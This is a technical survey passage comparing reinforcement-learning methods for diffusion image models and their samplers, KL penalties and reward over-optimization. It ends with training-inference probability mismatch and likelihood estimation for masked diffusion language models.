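Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, prove that CPS gets the noise level right but makes the samples too similar. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and x̂_0 is their average. An average varies less than the images themselves. By the law of total covariance, CPS's samples have less variance than they should whenever the noisy image leaves some doubt about the clean image and the noise behind it. If the sampler replaces all the noise in a very small step, the missing variance is

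(1 − t')² × (average remaining variance of x_0 given x_t)

Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution. At t = 0.5, the mixture x_t has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the best estimates of the clean number and the noise both equal x_t. A step of almost no length should leave this distribution unchanged. In such a step with η = 0.7, CPS multiplies x_t by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.454 = 0.727 and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.198. The variance falls by 7 per cent, to 0.727² × 0.5 + 0.198 ≈ 0.463.

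More steps do not remove the bias in CPS. Zou and colleagues tested CPS on data split evenly between an inner and an outer ring. It put too many points on the inner ring, and the outer ring's share did not approach one half even with 1,280 steps.

Their own sampler, PRECISE, goes back to the SDE but solves each step differently. Flow-GRPO's step keeps the velocity and the score constant until the step ends, although the fresh noise changes both at once. PRECISE keeps the predicted clean image constant instead, since removing noise is the network's job and a little more of it should not change the prediction much. The SDE then becomes linear and has an exact solution:

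x_(t') = (1 − t') x̂_0 + t' ρ n_θ + t' √(1 − ρ²) ε

ρ = ( t'(1 − t) / (t(1 − t')) )^(a²/2)

As in CPS, the squares of the noise terms add up to t'², but here ρ approaches 1 as the step shrinks, so a very small step changes almost nothing. The table compares the samplers at their usual settings for a step from t = 0.5 to t' = 0.4.

| Sampler | Old noise kept | Fresh noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
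| ODE | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Flow-GRPO, a = 0.7 | 0.351 | 0.221 | 0.415 |
| CPS, η = 0.7 | 0.182 | 0.356 | 0.400 |
| PRECISE, a = 1.5 | 0.253 | 0.309 | 0.400 |

PRECISE uses Flow-GRPO's formula for the noise strength, with a = 1.5 instead of 0.7. Zou and colleagues justify the formula by comparing the denoising from the ordinary velocity with the extra denoising that makes room for fresh noise. Under this formula, the extra denoising is a²/2 times the ordinary denoising at every noise level, or about 0.25 times at a = 0.7 and 1.1 times at a = 1.5. They recommend values of a near √2, which is also the memoryless level in Adjoint Matching.

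Setting a above 1.0 ruined Flow-GRPO's pictures, possibly because its steps left too much noise in them. Under its step formula with a = 1.5, a step from 0.9 to 0.8 would leave a noise level of 1.46, more than in the pure noise at the start. PRECISE performed well with a from 1.0 to 2.0, so the problem was probably Flow-GRPO's crude step and not the amount of noise added.

Zou and colleagues checked the approximation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by comparing each of the ten steps with a nearly exact result, which they got by dividing the step into 400 smaller ones. At a = 1.5, the average error was 0.048 for PRECISE and 0.485 for a step of Flow-GRPO's type. The gap would presumably be smaller at Flow-GRPO's own setting. PRECISE was least accurate near the clean end, where its error was 38 per cent of the other sampler's.

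PRECISE is also inexact with large steps, because it too uses the average clean image. In the example with normally distributed numbers, a step from 0.5 to 0.4 should give a variance of 0.52. PRECISE gives 0.46 and CPS gives 0.43. Flow-GRPO gives 0.50, so a sampler can have nearly the right overall variance and still leave too much noise in each image.

### What cleaner samplers gain in training

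Wang and Yu replaced the samplers in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO with CPS and used the simplified log-probability. The table shows the reward before training and after training with each sampler. The original sampler is DanceGRPO's for HPSv2 and Flow-GRPO's for the rest.

| Reward | Model | Before | Original sampler | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
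| HPSv2 | FLUX | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Text accuracy | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| GenEval | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

CPS raised the final reward for both models of human preference and slightly improved text accuracy. It learned faster on GenEval but reached the same final score. This pattern would be expected if leftover noise mainly distorts rewards that depend on image quality, but GenEval and text accuracy also had little room to improve because they were already close to their maximum. FLUX.1-schnell is a fast model that generates an image in four steps. With four steps and a = 0.7, Flow-GRPO's formula leaves a noise level of about 0.22.

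The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of leftover noise, because CPS also explores more than Flow-GRPO's sampler at the same noise setting. At η = 0.7, CPS replaces 79 per cent of the noise variance in each step. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, fresh noise makes up only 28 per cent of the variance in the step from 0.5 to 0.4. Models did not learn properly with either sampler at a setting of 0.1.

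Zou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with all four samplers, each at its default noise setting. One set of runs used 10 denoising steps and 3,000 updates, and another used 30 steps and 1,000 updates. Both took about three days. The table gives results for the 10-step runs. ImageReward was not a training reward.

| Sampler | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
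| DanceGRPO | 22.43 | 0.942 | 0.340 | 1.35 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 1.018 | 0.377 | 1.63 |
| CPS | 23.67 | 1.026 | 0.389 | 1.61 |
| PRECISE | 23.75 | 1.038 | 0.391 | 1.62 |

PRECISE took less training time to match the best earlier sampler's score on each training reward. The saving was 14.2 to 22.1 per cent with 10 steps and 13.1 to 53.2 per cent with 30. Its lead over CPS in final reward was small, and Flow-GRPO was slightly ahead of both on ImageReward. CPS's bias seems to harm training less than leftover noise does, at least for these rewards.

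On a newer model, FLUX.2 Klein, PRECISE needed 18.4 to 46.3 per cent fewer updates to match the best earlier score. On this model, CPS did worse than Flow-GRPO on PickScore, so preserving the noise level does not guarantee a better result. Zou and colleagues ran each training setting only once and did not ask people to judge the pictures.

They also tried to separate the effect of the better step from that of the noise schedule. Replacing DanceGRPO's step raised PickScore by 0.83, and changing the schedule added 0.49. But the first change also raised the noise setting from 0.3 to 0.7, so some of the 0.83 gain may come from extra exploration.

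### The loss of fast solvers

Adding noise also makes it harder to use high-order solvers, which rely on recent changes in velocity to take longer steps. They work well on the smooth path of an ODE, but the noise changes the path's direction randomly at every step.

Reusing velocities from earlier steps also makes it harder to compute how an update changes a step's probability. In Flow-GRPO, the mean of each step depends only on the current image. If the solver reuses earlier velocities, the mean also depends on earlier images, and the program has to run the network on those as well.

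Methods can limit the drop in fidelity by restricting where they add noise. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods, MixGRPO can use the high-order solver DPM-Solver++ outside its window of noisy steps. A variant, MixGRPO-Flash, narrows the window, takes larger ODE steps and cuts training time by 71 per cent. DGPO and the methods based on the denoising loss avoid the drop in fidelity altogether.

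Noise and high-order solvers are not strictly incompatible. The DPM-Solver family includes noisy versions, and Wang and Yu checked their noise levels. For a step from 0.5 to 0.4, the first-order noisy version of the original DPM-Solver leaves a noise level of 0.49. The corresponding version of DPM-Solver++ gives exactly 0.40, and the extra terms in its higher-order versions do not change the total. Its first-order step is

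(1 − t') x̂_0 + t' k n_θ + t' √(1 − k²) ε, with k = t'(1 − t) / (t(1 − t'))

This is the same as PRECISE's step at a = √2. A policy gradient could therefore start from an established family of solvers, although the likelihood would be harder to compute for the high-order ones.

### Switching the noise off

Even if the noisy sampler is perfect, its results may not match how the model behaves in use, because people normally run the ODE sampler. The two samplers agree only while the network outputs the average velocity of its pictures, and reward training does not enforce this because the reward depends only on the finished picture.

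Suppose training adds a vector d to the velocity at one step. The ODE sampler moves the image by an extra −Δt d. The SDE sampler uses the velocity twice, once directly and once in the noise estimate, so it moves the image by

−Δt ( 1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t) ) d

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the factor in brackets is 1 + a²/2, or 1.245 at a = 0.7. The samplers still agree if the new velocity is the average velocity for the pictures the model now makes, because the larger shift is then correct for the noisy path. If training changes only the last noisy step, the ODE sampler produces 80 per cent of the shift that was rewarded in the SDE sampler. A change at an early step can instead shift the ODE sampler's output more than the SDE sampler's, because later noise partly erases the change in the SDE sampler.

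Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, study the resulting reward gap, the difference between a trained model's reward with the noisy sampler and with the deterministic one. They first solve cases in which each sample is a single number. The data follow a standard normal distribution, the forward process adds noise until the noise's standard deviation reaches T, and the reward is highest at 1. Training adjusts one parameter that shifts the samples towards 1. With T = 10 and the standard amount of noise, their formulas show that the deterministic sampler shifts the samples 91 per cent as far as the noisy sampler does. The reward gap is at most about 1/(2T) when T is large. In a second type of diffusion model, it shrinks much faster, exponentially in T².

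For general networks they prove that

reward gap ≤ L_r C max(η, η²) √(1 + A)

Here η is the noise scale, with 1 as the standard level for diffusion models. L_r limits how fast the reward can change with the picture, A limits the average squared size of the network's output, and C depends on the diffusion schedule and on how sensitive the network is to its input. The bound grows at most with the square of the noise scale. C can grow exponentially with the network's sensitivity, so the bound does not give a practical estimate. It also does not apply to rewards that jump, such as a count of objects.

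Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on prompts naming animals, using a sampler that can exceed the standard noise level without changing the marginals. The model's ImageReward score was 0.32 before training. The table shows the scores after 200 training steps with ImageReward as the reward.

| Noise scale in training | Deterministic sampler | Noisy sampler | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
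| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Most of the improvement remained without the noise. A noise scale of 1.2 gave the best results with both samplers, even though the gap was larger than at 1.0, so the smallest gap is not the best guide to choosing the noise level. At 1.5, the gap was wider still and both scores were lower than at 1.2.

Fine-tuning does not seem to have caused this gap. At a noise scale of 1.2, the gap in ImageReward was already 0.16 before fine-tuning, larger than the 0.11 afterward. In theory there is no gap before fine-tuning, so the initial one must come from the finite number of steps, an inexact score or other approximations in the sampler.

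A longer run with PickScore as the reward shows a similar trend, except in PickScore itself. The gap in ImageReward fell from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 training steps, and the gaps in two other measures also shrank, while the PickScore gap moved between 0.09 and 0.18. The reward then collapsed at step 1,476, which the small ImageReward gap at step 1,400 did not predict. The ImageReward gap jumped to 0.564 and the PickScore gap to 0.907, with the deterministic sampler doing worse on both.

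The deterministic sampler sometimes does better than a noisy one. When Sheng and colleagues trained FLUX with MixGRPO at a noise scale of 1.2, the deterministic sampler scored consistently higher on ImageReward than the mixed sampler used in training. The robot controllers in π_RL also did better without noise.

### Damage that comes from the reward

A trained model can make bad pictures even if its sampler is accurate, because the reward may not measure everything people care about. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments help separate this problem from sampling error. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty, using the same noise level and number of steps. The original model's pictures scored 4.07 on DeQA, a model that rates visible distortions.

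| Training reward | Result without penalty | Result with penalty | DeQA without penalty | DeQA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The model learned the GenEval task equally well with and without the penalty, but image quality fell sharply without it. The detector checks only objects, colours and positions, so training could degrade everything else in the image. With PickScore, quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented both problems but required longer training. The sampler settings were the same with and without the penalty, so added noise alone cannot explain the difference.

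The two kinds of damage can still interact. A KL penalty keeps the velocity close to the original, which should also help the samplers agree. A developer can check for a sampler problem by running the same trained model with both samplers. If only one produces bad pictures, the mismatch is at least part of the cause, but if both do, the cause is more likely to be the reward or the updates.

In long runs without a KL penalty, McAllister and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO produced grid-like patterns that came and went. They regard these patterns as reward hacking, and never saw them with their own method, even after equally long training. They attribute a separate drift in style to Flow-GRPO's noisy updates, which push the model in directions the reward does not control.

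Liu and colleagues' survey lists CPS as a remedy for reward hacking, because a cleaner sampler gives the model fewer noise artifacts to exploit. Wang and Yu still consider reward hacking unsolved. Their sampler, CPS, leaves no noise in the pictures, but models trained with it often add too much detail because the reward models score such pictures higher.

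## Which approach raises reward with the least damage

A fair ranking of these methods would require training the same model on the same reward with each method, tuning them all equally hard, and measuring qualities that the reward doesn't cover. Most published comparisons don't meet these conditions. They usually appear in the paper that introduces a new method, and they compare it with Flow-GRPO or with scores copied from another paper. The best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which several teams have trained on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore.

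### Guidance changes the starting point

Zheng and colleagues raised the model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps of DiffusionNFT, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. But Flow-GRPO started from 0.63 with the same base model. The difference is classifier-free guidance, which combines the network's velocity with the prompt, v_c, and its velocity without the prompt, v_0:

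v = v_0 + w (v_c − v_0)

Guidance is off at w = 1, and a larger w exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium depends heavily on guidance, which raises its GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.63 and its ImageReward score from −0.58 to 0.85 without any training. The Flow-GRPO run used guidance, but the DiffusionNFT run did not.

About half of DiffusionNFT's gain therefore replaces what guidance would have supplied. That is still useful, because the finished model needs one network evaluation per sampling step instead of two. Zheng and colleagues also trained Flow-GRPO without guidance, and it reached 0.97 in 4,000 training steps. This reduces DiffusionNFT's lead in final score from 0.03 to 0.01, but DiffusionNFT still needs only a quarter as many training steps.

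Whether training did damage also depends on the baseline. After GenEval training without guidance, ImageReward was 0.74 for Flow-GRPO and 0.68 for DiffusionNFT. Both scores are far higher than the original model's score without guidance, but lower than its score with guidance. Someone who would otherwise have used guidance has therefore lost some general quality.

McAllister and colleagues repeated their training at guidance strengths of 1, 2 and 4.5. The large initial gap between the settings narrowed during training, but stronger guidance still improved the match to prompts and reduced diversity, both for Flow-GRPO and for their own method, FDFO. If only one method in a comparison uses guidance, the diversity results are therefore also unreliable.

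### Speed and held-out quality

In the table below, all runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) start without guidance. Zheng and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. *V-GRPO* adds runs of its own method and copies the other scores from earlier papers, including MixGRPO's. The last column gives ImageReward for runs that did not train on it. For the text-accuracy runs, both teams measured ImageReward with guidance on.

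| Base model | Training reward | Method | Steps | Final score | Held-out ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | V-GRPO | 600 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
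| SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | V-GRPO | 25 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 23.62 | 1.17 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 24.03 | 1.29 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | V-GRPO | 300 | 24.03 | 1.30 |
| SD3.5-M | Five rewards in stages | DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| SD3.5-M | Five rewards in stages | V-GRPO | 580 | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Four preference models | MixGRPO | 300 | 1.41 | none |
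| FLUX.1-dev | Four preference models | V-GRPO | 150 | 1.42 | none |
| FLUX.1-dev | Four preference models | V-GRPO | 300 | 1.45 | none |

Final scores on GenEval and text accuracy are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the methods, which differ much more in number of steps. DGPO and Flow-GRPO with a cleaner sampler also reached 0.97 on GenEval.

With GenEval as the reward, V-GRPO was the fastest, but its ImageReward score was only about half of the others'. With PickScore as the reward, it matched the best final score and had the highest ImageReward. The choice of reward probably explains much of this difference. GenEval's object detector doesn't measure most of a picture's quality, while PickScore and ImageReward are both meant to predict what people like. PickScore, however, misses some of what GenEval measures. After PickScore training, GenEval was 0.54 with Flow-GRPO and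 0.53 with DiffusionNFT, both below the original model's 0.63 with guidance. V-GRPO reached 0.66.

The multi-reward scores need careful interpretation because they average measures with very different scales. DiffusionNFT and V-GRPO both average 1.71 across eight scores, and an aesthetic score of about 6 makes up 44 per cent of the total. DiffusionNFT's better GenEval result, 0.94 against 0.91, raises its average by less than 0.004. On FLUX, almost four fifths of V-GRPO's lead over MixGRPO at 300 steps comes from ImageReward.

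The FLUX comparison also gives little evidence of damage. V-GRPO trained on all four measures that make up the score. In the evaluation, the trained model ran only the first 80 per cent of the denoising steps, and the original model finished the picture. MixGRPO introduced this precaution against reward hacking, so using it keeps the comparison fair, but it hides any harm that training does to the last steps.

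Steps can also differ in how much compute they use. In the five-reward runs, DiffusionNFT used 120 network evaluations per picture at each step: 40 to generate it, 40 with the old network and 40 with the new one. V-GRPO used 54 on average, since it trained at only 4 or 10 noise levels. With equal batches, V-GRPO's whole run needed about 6.5 times fewer evaluations than DiffusionNFT's. Some of this saving comes from a setting that could also be lowered in DiffusionNFT. V-GRPO and MixGRPO use similar compute per step, so V-GRPO, which needs half as many steps, also needs roughly half the compute.

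### Training time

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT trains 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. The step counts in the table differ by factors of only 2 to 7. The larger figures presumably reflect faster steps, or the time each run took to reach a common reward.

McAllister and colleagues ran both FDFO and Flow-GRPO themselves, with no KL penalty or guidance in the main tests. They searched Flow-GRPO's settings and found the official defaults close to optimal, except for a moving average of the weights, which made results worse. With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO reached 23.43 after 1,000 rounds, and FDFO scored slightly higher much sooner. The gap was wider when the reward was a vision-language model's judgment of whether the picture matched its caption.

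On a combination of the two rewards, FDFO reached a chosen level 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 sampling steps, and 5 times as fast with 10. Part of this difference comes from software overhead. In the reported timings, each round of the official Flow-GRPO code took 75 per cent longer than its computations required with 40 steps, and 87 per cent longer with 10. FDFO's overheads were 2 and 9 per cent. Without these overheads, FDFO would be about 11 times as fast with 40 steps and 3 times as fast with 10.

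Better software can make training much faster. Ping and colleagues encoded the prompts and stored them before training on FLUX, rather than encoding them again at every step. This cut the time per step from 144 to 83 seconds without changing the algorithm.

The fastest version of Neighbor GRPO took 45 seconds per iteration, compared with 238 for DanceGRPO, largely because of settings that other methods could adopt. He et al. report better pictures than existing methods after only four hours of training.

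### What a KL penalty protects

The clearest evidence about damage comes from changing one setting within one method. In the GenEval runs by Liu and colleagues, the DeQA score for image quality was 4.01 with a KL penalty and 2.77 without it, at the same GenEval accuracy. On general prompts, the ImageReward preference score fell from 0.87 to 0.44 without the penalty and rose to 1.03 with it.

Stopping training early is simpler than adding a penalty, but Liu and colleagues found that the two are not equivalent, because a run that stops early gives up some of the reward. The penalized run learned more slowly at first, then reached the same reward as the unpenalized run while keeping its image quality nearly intact. Some prompts still led to reward hacking despite the penalty.

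Quality scores can also fail to reflect serious damage. ImageReward rose to 1.24 in the PickScore run without the penalty, even though diversity collapsed. None of the scores in the table above measures diversity, so a method could do well on all of them while producing almost the same picture every time.

McAllister and colleagues found that diversity fell with every reward they tried, fastest with PickScore and slowest with the caption-matching reward. FDFO lost diversity sooner than Flow-GRPO but also gained reward sooner, and at equal reward the two had lost about the same amount of diversity. A KL penalty preserved more diversity with either method but lowered prompt matching and preference scores. FDFO needed a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO's default to get the best balance.

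He et al. point to another source of sameness. Late in training, the pictures in a group earn similar rewards, but GRPO's scaling turns the tiny differences into updates as large as usual, which can lead to generic, averaged faces in portraits. Neighbor GRPO reweights groups to try to reduce this effect.

### Drift under long training

McAllister and colleagues argue that the noise in Flow-GRPO's updates itself causes damage. In pretraining, the data determine one best velocity field, so training keeps correcting every property of the pictures, whereas reward training corrects only the properties the reward measures. If the updates are very noisy, the other properties drift, and these side effects eventually limit how long training can continue.

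The randomness comes from giving every denoising step credit for the whole path's reward. Suppose that 40 steps make independent, normally distributed contributions of equal size to the reward. Each contribution then has a correlation of 1/√40, or 0.16, with the total and matches its sign only about 55 per cent of the time. The other 45 per cent of updates reinforce noise that lowered the reward or discourage noise that raised it. With 10 steps, about 60 per cent of updates are helpful.

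On average the direction is right. Zheng and colleagues show this with Stein's identity, which for a step with mean μ and noise of strength s gives

E[ R(μ + sε) ε ] = s E[ ∇R(μ + sε) ]

Here R(·) is the reward that results from the remaining sampling steps. Flow-GRPO thus estimates a smoothed version of the gradient that reward backpropagation computes directly, but its estimate has more variance. If a property does not affect the reward, the average update does not shift it in either direction, and any drift in that property comes from the variance.

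Useful movement grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while random movement grows in proportion to √T. If the random part of each update were 20 times as long as the useful part, the two totals would be equal after 400 updates. But once the reward stops improving, the useful part shrinks and the random part continues, so drift should be most visible late in training.

The long runs partly support it. Flow-GRPO improved for about 500 rounds before artifacts appeared. Its pictures had vertical stripes at round 600 and strong horizontal ones at round 830, which were gone five rounds later. At rounds 670 and 1,000, most prompts produced simple, cartoon-like pictures. This intermittent damage looks more like random drift than steady exploitation of a flaw in the reward.

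FDFO's pictures also deteriorated, though without stripes. They looked best after about 200 rounds. With further training, the colours became steadily more saturated, diversity fell, and eventually the PickScore part of the combined reward fell too. Less noisy updates seem to prevent the wandering but not over-optimization. The loss of diversity was also the same at equal reward, which suggests that random updates are not its main cause.

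An ablation by McAllister and colleagues raises a further doubt. They turned Flow-GRPO into FDFO one change at a time, and the table shows how well pictures matched their prompts at each step.

| Version | After 200 rounds | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| With FDFO's sampler | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| With finite-difference updates as well | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Full FDFO | 82.1 | 84.3 |

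The new updates made learning much faster but raised the best score by only 0.1. If random updates limited Flow-GRPO's best score, replacing them should have raised it more. The sampler made a larger difference, and the noise it leaves in pictures could also have contributed to the stripes. But the experiment used only one measure of prompt matching, so it does not rule out drift in style.

### Comparisons that include reward gradients

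McAllister and colleagues also compared FDFO with ReFL, which differentiates the reward, and with DDPO, DPO, reward-weighted regression and plain fine-tuning, using PickScore as the reward. FDFO did best, reaching 23.76 after generating 400,000 pictures. Online DPO, the strongest preference method, scored 0.61 lower. The researchers had to estimate how many pictures ReFL and DDPO used, so the efficiency comparison with those two is approximate.

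Longer training did not change how FDFO compared with its reward-gradient variants. The best prompt-matching scores were 84.3 for full FDFO, 83.7 with the true reward gradient, and 68.8 with that gradient backpropagated through the sampler. The 68.8 reflects only one way of backpropagating, since LeapAlign, which uses another, slightly outscored MixGRPO on GenEval.

The human ratings that Shen and colleagues collected are a better measure of damage. They fell after training with either ReFL or DanceGRPO, and changing the reward helped far more than changing how the generator learned from it.

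Ping and colleagues reimplemented three methods developed by others, Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM, in a shared framework called Flow-Factory. With PickScore as the reward, each method matched its original implementation within a similar number of steps. This is good evidence that the gains are reproducible, but it does not show how the methods rank, because the paper gives only reward curves and sample pictures, with no final scores or measure of diversity. The experiments did not include reward backpropagation.

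### Which differences survive unequal tuning

The best-supported difference between methods is that Flow-GRPO learns more slowly. DiffusionNFT, DGPO and FDFO all learned faster in tests by separate teams, and McAllister and colleagues tried seriously to tune Flow-GRPO first. The size of the advantage is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about 2 to 25 times depending on the reward, the number of sampling steps, the software and whether the comparison counts steps or hours.

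V-GRPO's lead over DiffusionNFT and MixGRPO is weaker evidence. Its developers tuned the clipping ranges, the KL weight, the number of noise draws and the number of updates per batch, and they switched safeguards between training stages. The competing scores came from papers whose developers had not tuned their methods for the same comparison. With such tuning, a twofold or threefold advantage could shrink considerably. The GenEval differences are even smaller, at 0.01 to 0.03, and the published tables give no range over repeated runs.

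Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty by comparing Flow-GRPO with and without it, so the measured effect doesn't depend on how well anyone tuned a competing method. A developer who wants to avoid damage therefore has better evidence for choosing a suitable reward and penalty, and for measuring diversity, than for choosing among the faster methods.

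## Text models that do not draw one token at a time

Ordinary language models suit policy gradients because they draw each token from a known distribution. Two newer kinds of text model lose this advantage. Masked diffusion models fill in many tokens over several rounds, and latent-reasoning models do part of their reasoning in continuous vectors. Even with ordinary models, the probabilities used in training often differ slightly from those that produced the text.

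### When the recorded probabilities are wrong

During reinforcement learning, developers usually run an inference engine such as vLLM to generate answers quickly and a separate training engine to compute the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their results differ because they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the inference engine and the training engine gave to each token in a sentence written by the model Qwen3-8B. Most tokens had almost the same probability in both engines. But where the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", the training engine gave a 56 per cent probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small,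 but the largest differences were near 1, which means the two engines' probabilities for the same token differed by a factor of about 2.7.

To test whether such differences matter, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. They then used plain REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks), on mathematics. The reward on problems from the 2024 AIME competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact.

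Exact matching slows generation, so developers more often multiply each token's gradient by a correction, k, the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exact ratio removes the bias in each token's distribution but lets a few tokens dominate the gradient. They cap it at

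1 + λ(1 − p)

where p is the training engine's probability for the token and λ is 2.3. The cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.23 for one with a probability of 0.9. On five mathematics benchmarks, a small mixture-of-experts model averaged 31.0 per cent without correction, 32.5 with the exact ratio, 31.4 with a fixed cap of 2, and 34.8 with the variable cap. A simpler rule that ignores tokens with extreme ratios reached 34.2.

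In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios and discarding answers with a large total mismatch brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model close to the results of exact matching. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that such corrections sometimes only delay a collapse.

The best correction for training-inference mismatch also depends on its cause. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on Countdown. With a low-precision sampler, accuracy was 26.4 per cent uncorrected and 43.2 per cent with capped ratios. Score centering, which subtracts the average of ∇log p under the sampler, reached 46.5 per cent, the same as training without a mismatch. When the sampler instead kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps, score centering reached only 12.2 per cent alone and 32.0 per cent with capped ratios.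 The test had only 64 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

### Tokens the sampler leaves out

Developers create a second mismatch on purpose when they exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

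Take the earlier policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and exclude the first option. The sampler draws the other two with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. If training still uses the original policy, the average gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is the difference between the two distributions:

(0, 0.625, 0.375) − (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) = (−0.2, +0.125, +0.075)

With exact sampling this average would be zero, so a baseline would add no bias. With truncated sampling, adding a constant to every advantage pushes the model towards or away from the truncated distribution. The likelihood ratio does not correct this, because it is 0.8 for both remaining options and so only shrinks the push by a fifth. The excluded option is never sampled, so the ratio cannot give it more weight.

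Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured the effect on a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model. After ten training steps with truncated sampling, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 78.7 to 75.3 per cent. When the training program rescaled its probabilities over the same tokens as the sampler, accuracy instead rose to 84.2 per cent, about the same as with exact sampling. The starting model had already gone through 20 uncorrected steps, so part of the gain may be recovery from those steps. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, correcting with likelihood ratios left 98 per cent of the entropy drift in place.

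Large developers already use this correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes storing the sampler's list of permitted tokens and reapplying it in training. The training engine also reuses the sampler's choice of subnetworks, which the developers found crucial for stability. For ordinary language models, then, the likelihood is tractable but easy to get wrong, and fixing it mostly means carefully recording the sampler's choices and reusing them in training.

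### Filling in masked text

A masked diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. In each round, the network predicts a distribution for every masked position at once. The sampler draws a candidate token for each of these positions, keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities, and leaves the rest masked. Most of the experiments below use LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. In a common setup, it generates 256 tokens in 128 rounds, working through blocks of 32 positions from left to right.

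The candidates are random, so several answers to one prompt will differ, as GRPO requires. But the probability of an answer is hard to compute, because the sampler can reach the same text by filling in its positions in many orders, and the probabilities of all these orders must be summed. A block of 32 tokens, filled in one at a time, has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

A two-word answer, "New York", is short enough to work out. Suppose that with both words masked, the network gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "York" 0.4. Once "New" is in place, "York" has a probability of 0.9, and once "York" is in place, "New" has 0.95. If the sampler picks the first position at random, the probability of the answer is

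½ (0.5 × 0.9) + ½ (0.4 × 0.95) = 0.225 + 0.19 = 0.415

A policy gradient could instead use the probability of the order that the sampler followed, as DDPO does with the denoising path of an image. But the network would have to run with gradients for every round, 128 times in the setup above, whereas an ordinary language model needs one pass. The order also depends on the network's confidence, so the path's probability has to include the choice of positions. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds a term for this choice and reports that it greatly improves performance.

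### Three estimates of the likelihood

The estimate that needs the least computation comes from *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Its algorithm, diffu-GRPO, masks the whole answer, runs the network once, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. For "New York" this gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, less than half the true value, because it treats the two words as independent. The algorithm also masks different random parts of the prompt at each update, which Zhao and colleagues found allows more updates on each batch.

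A second estimate is the ELBO, which is also the model's pretraining objective. The program masks a random share t of the finished answer and checks how well the network fills the gaps:

log p_θ(x) ≥ E[ (1/t) Σ log p_θ(x_i | x_t) ]

The sum covers the masked positions, and x_t is the partly masked text. For the two-word answer, the bound is ½ log(0.5 × 0.9) + ½ log(0.4 × 0.95), which corresponds to a probability of 0.4135. This is very close to 0.415, but the gap can grow with longer texts.

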